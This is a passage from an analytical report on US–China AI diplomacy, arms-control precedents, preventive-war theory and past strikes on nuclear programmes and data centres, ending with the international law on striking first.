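| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but it does not appear in the Chinese text. The difference is harmless in an agreement to talk but could be serious in a treaty, because a ban on "super intelligence" might cover every chatbot or only systems far beyond human ability.

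Neither text says what counts as an incident. Two months later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A warning also cannot arrive until the developer notices the problem, and OpenAI was slow to notice in July.

Bessent had expected the November exchange to cover ways of testing models before release. Its main public result was a broad understanding between the two presidents, who met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military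 operation without human involvement.

The Chinese account is vaguer. The official report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), says Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. It mentions neither the military promise nor a session of the AI dialogue. Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would extend that agreement if China confirmed it. The military promise would be almost impossible to verify, because a foreign government cannot see whether an officer weighed an attack carefully or just approved what a machine recommended.

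The talks may still be worth having. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking to each other before they face an emergency. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### China's own proposals

China has proposed more international plans for governing AI than the Trump administration has, but its plans focus on access and sovereignty. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that AI should stay under human control and that people should be able to review, monitor and trace it. It also opposes technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology, an obvious reference to American export controls.

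In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, on helping poorer countries develop AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan for global AI governance and proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xi unveiled a year later. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that China also courts other countries with open-source AI.

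None of these proposals would cap training or allow foreign inspectors into data centres. The emphasis on sovereignty would make inspections awkward, and open models make a limit on capabilities harder to enforce, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. However, a Chinese framework for AI safety, revised in 2025, lists loss of control among the risks, so the two governments have at least one concern in common.

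PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) says each country sees the other as the problem. One possible trade that would ease this is for Washington to license better chips for Chinese data centres that accept monitoring, and to open some American data centres to the same checks. China would gain computing power, and the United States would learn where it was. But Washington would have to negotiate over export controls, which Bessent has refused to do.

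### What earlier treaties suggest

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should give something up first. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage dangerous nuclear facilities everywhere. The United States would destroy its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and objected to inspections and to losing its veto over punishments.

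China could make a similar complaint about an AI agreement that began with inspections and left export controls until later. But it is in a much better bargaining position than the Soviet Union was in 1946, when the United States alone had the bomb. Chinese companies are only months behind the frontier, so China has a great deal to offer in exchange for American restraint. Both countries would also give up more by holding back than they would have in 1946, because AI is already part of their economies.

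Later negotiators made progress by banning what each side could detect from far away. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests. The Americans had wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to tell such tests from earthquakes, but Khrushchev had offered no more than three.

An AI agreement could likewise start with the largest data centres and training runs. Unlike a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, though, it could become harder to verify over time. Permitted AI research could make the forbidden training runs small enough to conceal, as in the hidden-cluster example, whereas the superpowers' continued underground testing did not make atmospheric tests any easier to hide.

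Inspections became possible later. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles. For 13 years, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors watched one in Utah. The treaty shows that rivals can accept foreign inspectors at secret military sites when both want the result. But AI would be harder to inspect, because a chip looks the same whatever it is doing, whereas inspectors could recognise a banned missile largely by its size. A developer can also keep a copy of a banned model on a few hard drives, so deleting a model, unlike destroying a missile, may not be permanent.

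The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people in laboratories that could pass for civilian ones. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth, but the scale of the programme became clear only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

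AI is easier to monitor than biological weapons for now, because it depends on scarce chips that outsiders could count, and germs need no such equipment. Monitoring AI would get harder as the number of chips needed for a dangerous model fell. The Soviet case also shows that suspicions of cheating can take years to prove. Thirteen years passed between the Sverdlovsk leak and Yeltsin's admission, and a government cheating on an AI agreement might need only one year to succeed.

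## What the record of preventive attacks suggests

A government that suspected a rival of cheating on an AI agreement, or had no agreement to rely on, might consider attacking before the rival succeeded. Governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons since 1945. They have discussed preventive attacks far more often than they have launched them, and the results of those attacks have ranged from a lasting success to a war that is still going on.

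### Why states fight over a future shift in power

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, gives two main reasons why they may fail. First, each government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has an incentive to exaggerate them. Second, one government may be unable to trust the other to keep the bargain later, because no higher authority can enforce it.

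Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains how distrust of this kind leads to preventive war. A weaker country that is gaining power can promise its rival a generous share of whatever they are disputing. Once it is stronger, it will want to break the promise, and it will certainly do so if the shift in power is large and fast enough. The rival foresees this and attacks while it still has the advantage.

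Suppose, with invented numbers, that countries A and B dispute a territory worth 100 now and 100 later. A would win a war 70 per cent of the time today but only 30 per cent of the time later, and each side would lose 20 from the fighting itself. Fighting now gives A an expected 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120. To avoid war, B could let A have everything now. But later A could expect only 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 from fighting, so B would have no reason to leave it more than that. The best peaceful offer A can believe is therefore worth 110, which is less than 120, so A attacks. If B could commit itself to leaving A 40 later, A would get 140 and B 60. Both would do better than in a war, from which B can expect only 40.

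If A's chance of winning fell only to 50 per cent, it could count on 30 later, and the best peaceful offer would be worth 130. The two countries could then avoid war without trusting each other. Rivals should therefore be able to adjust peacefully if AI shifts power slowly. A sudden jump, like the one some people expect from recursive self-improvement, is much more dangerous.

Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses how the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro refined the theory of preventive war. They argue that many countries gain power by choice, for example by building a nuclear weapon. If rivals could see such a project from the start, the threat of attack should deter it. Wars happen when rivals cannot see clearly what a country is doing, so they may miss a real project or attack one that does not exist.

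Analysts who apply this theory to AI disagree about the danger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents a framework of the pressures for such an attack and applies it to AGI. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It finds that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. That is plausible, because a country that already had AGI might be better able to carry out the attack. However, the United States had a monopoly on nuclear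 weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack to preserve it.

### When a strike would pay

Suppose a government thinks a rival has a 30 per cent chance of using AI to dominate it. Suppose also that a strike on the rival's project would work half the time, and that the resulting delay would remove a third of the expected harm. The expected benefit of the strike is then 0.30 × 0.50 × ⅓, or 5 per cent of the harm domination would cause. The strike is worthwhile only if the harm it is expected to cause, including harm from any war it starts, is smaller than that.

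| Chance of dominance | Chance the strike works | Harm the delay removes | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | One third | 5% of the loss feared |
| 30% | 50% | All | 15% |
| 60% | 50% | One third | 10% |
| 60% | 90% | All | 54% |

The bottom row shows how attractive a strike can look to a leader who is sure that the threat is real and that his air force will succeed. In the top row, a strike with a one in four chance of starting a war is worthwhile only if that war would be less than a fifth as bad as the rival's dominance. A nuclear war with China would almost certainly be too destructive to meet this condition, unless the loss the leader feared was human extinction.

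The calculation also assumes that a failed strike leaves the danger unchanged. If failure instead made the rival try harder, raising its chance of dominance from 30 to 40 per cent, the added harm would cancel the whole benefit of a successful strike, and an attack would not be worthwhile even if it had no other downsides.

### The nuclear cases

| Case | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–1950 | The United States decided against an attack | None |
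| China, 1963–1964 | The United States decided against an attack | None |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed a reactor | Disputed |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor | No known attempt to rebuild |
| Iran, about 2009–2010 | Malware damaged centrifuges | Almost none to two years |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed enrichment plants | Early estimates ran from months to two years |

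Several prominent people wanted the United States to use its lead in nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union before that lead disappeared. While the United States was still the only nuclear power, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. In 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, General Orvil Anderson of the Air War College told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic bases in a week if ordered to. The Air Force suspended him, and President Truman said publicly that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

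The government also had practical reasons to refuse. NSC-68, a secret strategy review from April 1950, concluded that a nuclear attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. Those who wanted war were right that Stalin would get the bomb, but the Soviet Union never used it in war. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows that this was partly luck.

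President Kennedy took the idea of attacking China more seriously. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. American officials also discussed parachuting saboteurs from Taiwan into China, and the armed forces studied bombing.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear program in 1964. He said that a few bombs would not make China a match for the United States, and that an attack might miss important sites and would gain only a few years. In September, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested one the next month. It used enriched uranium, but American analysts had expected plutonium, so an attack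 based on their assessment could have missed the most important plant. Relations between the two countries later improved, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

### Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has used Iraqi sources to show that the raid probably made Iraq more determined to build a bomb. Before the raid, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build one but had not firmly decided to do so. Afterwards Saddam Hussein began a secret weapons programme based on enriching uranium. By one widely quoted estimate, its staff grew from 400 to 7,000. Foreign intelligence agencies missed most of it until after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found that Iraq might have been only a few years from a weapon.

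Iraq lost its reactor in the raid and still had no bomb ten years later, as the raid's defenders point out. But the raid may have led Iraq to replace a slow, visible programme with a larger secret one. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French engineers and international inspectors would have been watching it. The simple calculation leaves out the possibility that a successful strike raises the rival's later chance of success.

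Syria is the best example for supporters of preventive attack. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a nearly finished reactor at al-Kibar, which Syria had built with North Korean help. President Bush had declined to bomb it, partly because his intelligence agencies had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel kept quiet about the raid, so President Assad could pretend that nothing important had happened. He did not retaliate, and nobody has found evidence that Syria rebuilt the reactor before his government fell in 2024.

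When Israel attacked Syria's reactor, it had several advantages that an attacker of an AI project would probably lack. The reactor project depended on one building and on foreign expertise that Syria could not easily replace. Syria was also militarily weak and had hidden the reactor in breach of its international obligations, so it had little to gain by complaining.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the closest precedent for the sabotage that MAIM's supporters have in mind. The malware, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, changed the speed of centrifuges at Natanz in Iran until some of them broke, while operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010.

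Estimates of the delay run from almost nothing to about two years. Iran's total output of enriched uranium kept rising during 2010, but it might have risen faster without the attack. The malware also spread to computers around the world, which is how security researchers discovered it in June 2010. Iran invested more in its own cyber forces but did not go to war over the attack. American officials blamed Iran for a 2012 attack that disabled about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco.

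Sabotage of an AI training run could work similarly, by introducing small errors that engineers mistake for their own. It would be cheap and easy to deny, but Stuxnet suggests that it would delay the project by months rather than years.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The fighting ended after 12 days. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) knew to be operating. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years.

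The bombing left it unclear what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. By the IAEA's measure, that is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. Seventeen months after the attack, the agency still could not account for the uranium, and its inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed sites.

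An attack can destroy information as well as machines, as happened with a fourth plant. Iran told the IAEA on 12 June 2025 that it had an enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that it would not discuss inspections while President Trump was threatening further attacks (Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). Iran has also raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90 per cent, according to Stephen N R in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*.

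The peace lasted eight months, until the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June did not end the war. In early December the two sides were still exchanging strikes, and the American navy was blockading Iranian ports, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Trump said on 1 December that the United States no longer needed an agreement, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026).

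The 2026 war had wider aims than stopping a bomb, so blaming the June 2025 strikes for all the harm it did would be unfair. But those strikes did not remove the fear that had led to them. Supporters can point out that Iran has no bomb and has lost the plants it would most easily have used to make one. With inspectors shut out, though, nobody outside Iran can say how long the delay will last.

### A nuclear-armed target

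None of the countries attacked in these cases had nuclear weapons. The nearest precedent for attacking a nuclear-armed country is from 1969, when a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not attack, even though it had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had only a few.

Thirty years after his original paper, Fearon argued in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI is unlikely to let any country escape nuclear retaliation. To disarm a well-prepared rival, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores almost simultaneously, and could never rehearse the whole operation against the real target. If the plan had 100 necessary steps and each had a 99 per cent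 chance of working, the whole plan would have a 37 per cent chance. The defender could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities.

Fearon writes that before nuclear weapons, the stronger side in a conflict between great powers could win even if it cared less about the outcome. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has a tiny economy, but no country can safely invade it. If China or the United States came second in the AI race, it would likewise still be able to resist conquest.

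If Fearon is right, the case for a preventive strike is weaker because the attacker has less to fear from losing the race and more to fear from the war. He makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, and he offers no considered view on AI that escapes human control. His argument is therefore a stronger reply to a government that fears domination than to one that fears extinction.

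Leaders may act on their fears even if he is right. In the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do, whether or not they are right. He adds that nobody, including the country that would have to decide whether to retaliate, knows in advance how large an attack on data centres would provoke a nuclear response.

Mueller also notes that a country could make its threats of retaliation more believable by placing likely targets near civilians, because an attack would then seem more likely to escalate. By the same reasoning, MAIM's rule that data centres should be built far from cities could make an attack more tempting.

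China might not want to attack. Mueller suggests that Beijing could let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and try to use them better. Attacking the data centres would then destroy something China hoped to exploit.

### Data centres in the 2026 war

The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf provided the first real evidence of what such an attack achieves. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, which Amazon confirmed the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region went offline. Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) describes further disruption later that month.

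By August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the region, including one in Iran, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Iran had also published a list of 29 technology sites it planned to strike. The CNN article dates the first attack on the Bahrain site to 30 April, which contradicts Amazon's statements in March. A second attack on the site came on 21 July.

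The attacks did lasting damage to the buildings but much less harm to Amazon's customers. Amazon designs its network so that other data centres can take over when one fails, and the disruption in March was local (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). Six months later, Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. Most customers had moved their work elsewhere (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

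These strikes hit general cloud services, and Iran said it chose Amazon because the company works for the American military. They are therefore weak evidence about how a government would respond to an attack on its main AI project. They do show that cheap drones can disable an expensive data centre for many months. Owners can do little to strengthen buildings this large, though the Emirates is considering putting future ones underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

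AI research would recover more slowly than ordinary cloud services, because a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips working closely together, and few sites have that many. But a country with many large sites would still recover fairly soon. If its computing capacity normally doubles every nine months, it could replace a quarter of its chips in just under four months, and half in nine. An attacker would also have to destroy every copy of the model's weights. Those copies would be hard to find, since they take up far less room than the few hundred kilograms of uranium that Iran could apparently hide from inspectors.

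The estimate assumes that new chips keep arriving. China would need longer than the United States because export controls limit what it can buy. An attacker that wanted a longer delay would therefore target the chip supply.

### Taiwan's chip plants

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes roughly nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. It has opened a factory in Arizona, but most of its advanced production is still in Taiwan. The island imports nearly all its energy and lies about 160 kilometres from the Chinese coast, so China could stop the factories with a blockade, without firing at them.

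The United States would lose more AI computing power than China, because American rules already prevent TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies. Existing data centres would keep working, but if American capacity stopped growing for 18 months instead of doubling every nine months, it would end up at a quarter of its expected size. China has about a seventh of America's AI computing power, and its factories cannot yet double its capacity every nine months. Even if they could, China would take about two years to catch up.

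This gives Beijing a possible way to slow American AI without attacking American territory, but it would do China enormous harm. Chinese industry also buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan, a blockade would disrupt China's trade, and the United States might go to war. Interest in AI alone would be a poor reason to accept all that. The greater danger is that it could be the deciding factor for a government that already wanted Taiwan and thought its chances of taking it were getting worse.

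In 2021 the strategists Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested that Taiwan could deter an invasion by threatening to destroy TSMC's factories. The threat depends on China needing the factories. Export controls weaken the threat, because the fewer advanced chips China can buy from Taiwan, the less it loses if production stops.

An American attack on Chinese data centres would also raise the danger, because China could retaliate against Taiwan instead of the United States. The United States might then lose the chip supply its lead depends on.

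### Acting on bad information

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the clearest example of a preventive attack based on faulty intelligence. The American and British governments told the public that Saddam Hussein was hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding his nuclear programme. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The war killed almost 4,500 American soldiers and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

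Intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's weapons programs before 1991, which made them more willing to believe the worst about those programs in 2003. Analysts who missed DeepSeek's progress in 2024 could overcorrect in the same way.

Sarah Kreps, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues' volume, thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period when nobody can tell how close a rival is to AGI. She argues that faster and more open development could make the world safer by shortening that period. Miles Brundage replies in his own chapter that speed is itself a danger, because it leads companies and governments to take less care. The Iraqi case supports Kreps's view that uncertainty can do harm. Openness would help at any speed, but Powell's theory is a reason to doubt that faster development would, since promises are hardest to believe when power shifts rapidly.

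### War games

Researchers have no real AGI crisis to study, so they have turned to games. The largest published set comes from Intelligence Rising, in which players make decisions as governments and AI companies over several rounds. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described 43 of these games in 2024. They found that races between players were destabilising and that stolen technology often changed the course of a game. Players sometimes reached international agreements but had trouble keeping them. These findings are based on the recollections of the people who ran the games, who also decide what happens after each move.

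The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, held about 25 exercises while preparing its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Participants played political leaders, company heads and AI systems. In the scenario, American officials draw up plans to attack Chinese data centres, and Chinese leaders consider moving against Taiwan. The exercises informed the scenario but are not independent evidence for it, because the same people designed both.

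In the RAND exercises, players' advice to the American president depended on what they expected of AGI. This fits the strike calculation, in which a government that is more confident in its forecast can justify much greater losses from an attack.

None of these games can show how likely a real attack is. Even if no player had attacked in any of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, the chance of an attack in the next game could still be about 7 per cent, and that figure applies only to the game. The organisers choose how powerful AGI is and how much each side knows, which largely determines whether a strike makes sense. Players also know that nobody will die. Games are more useful for revealing practical gaps, such as the lack of an agreed way for a president to check whether a report about a Chinese model is true.

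### The law on striking first

The United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

Many lawyers think a state may also use force just before it is attacked. They usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, replied that such an act was lawful only if the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". An attack on a rival's unfinished data centre would not come close to meeting that test. Mueller likewise notes that pre-emptive war may be legal but merely preventive war usually is not.

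The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Osirak as a breach of the UN Charter. Governments have since tried to stretch the definition of an imminent threat. The Bush administration argued in 2002 that terrorism and weapons of mass destruction required a broader definition. In June 2025 the United States told the Security Council that its strikes on Iran were collective self-defence with Israel.

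Some lawyers would judge a strike in self-defence by whether it was the state's last chance to prevent a grave attack, rather than by how soon the attack would come. This test offers the most promising legal argument for striking an AI project, because a superintelligence might leave no later opportunity. But the attacker would still have to show that the rival intended to use the system as a weapon. If the attacker instead feared that the rival would lose control of the system, there would be no planned attack to prevent, and it is unsettled whether the law of self-defence covers a danger that a state creates by accident.

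The ban on threats is a problem for MAIM. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that if a use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too. The rules may also cover cyber sabotage. A group of experts who studied the law for a NATO-backed centre agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force, but disagreed on whether it was serious enough to count as an armed attack.

Once a war has begun, a separate body of law governs what may be attacked. A data centre is normally a civilian object, but it can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. The same building may hold both hospital records and military intelligence, and the political scientist Andrew Reddie told CNN that data centres aren't labelled to show what is inside.

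A treaty banning superintelligence could make force more politically legitimate, but it could not override the UN Charter. The treaty's members would still need the Security Council's approval to bomb a country that had not attacked anyone. The United States and China both have vetoes on the Council, so either could block a resolution authorising an attack on it.
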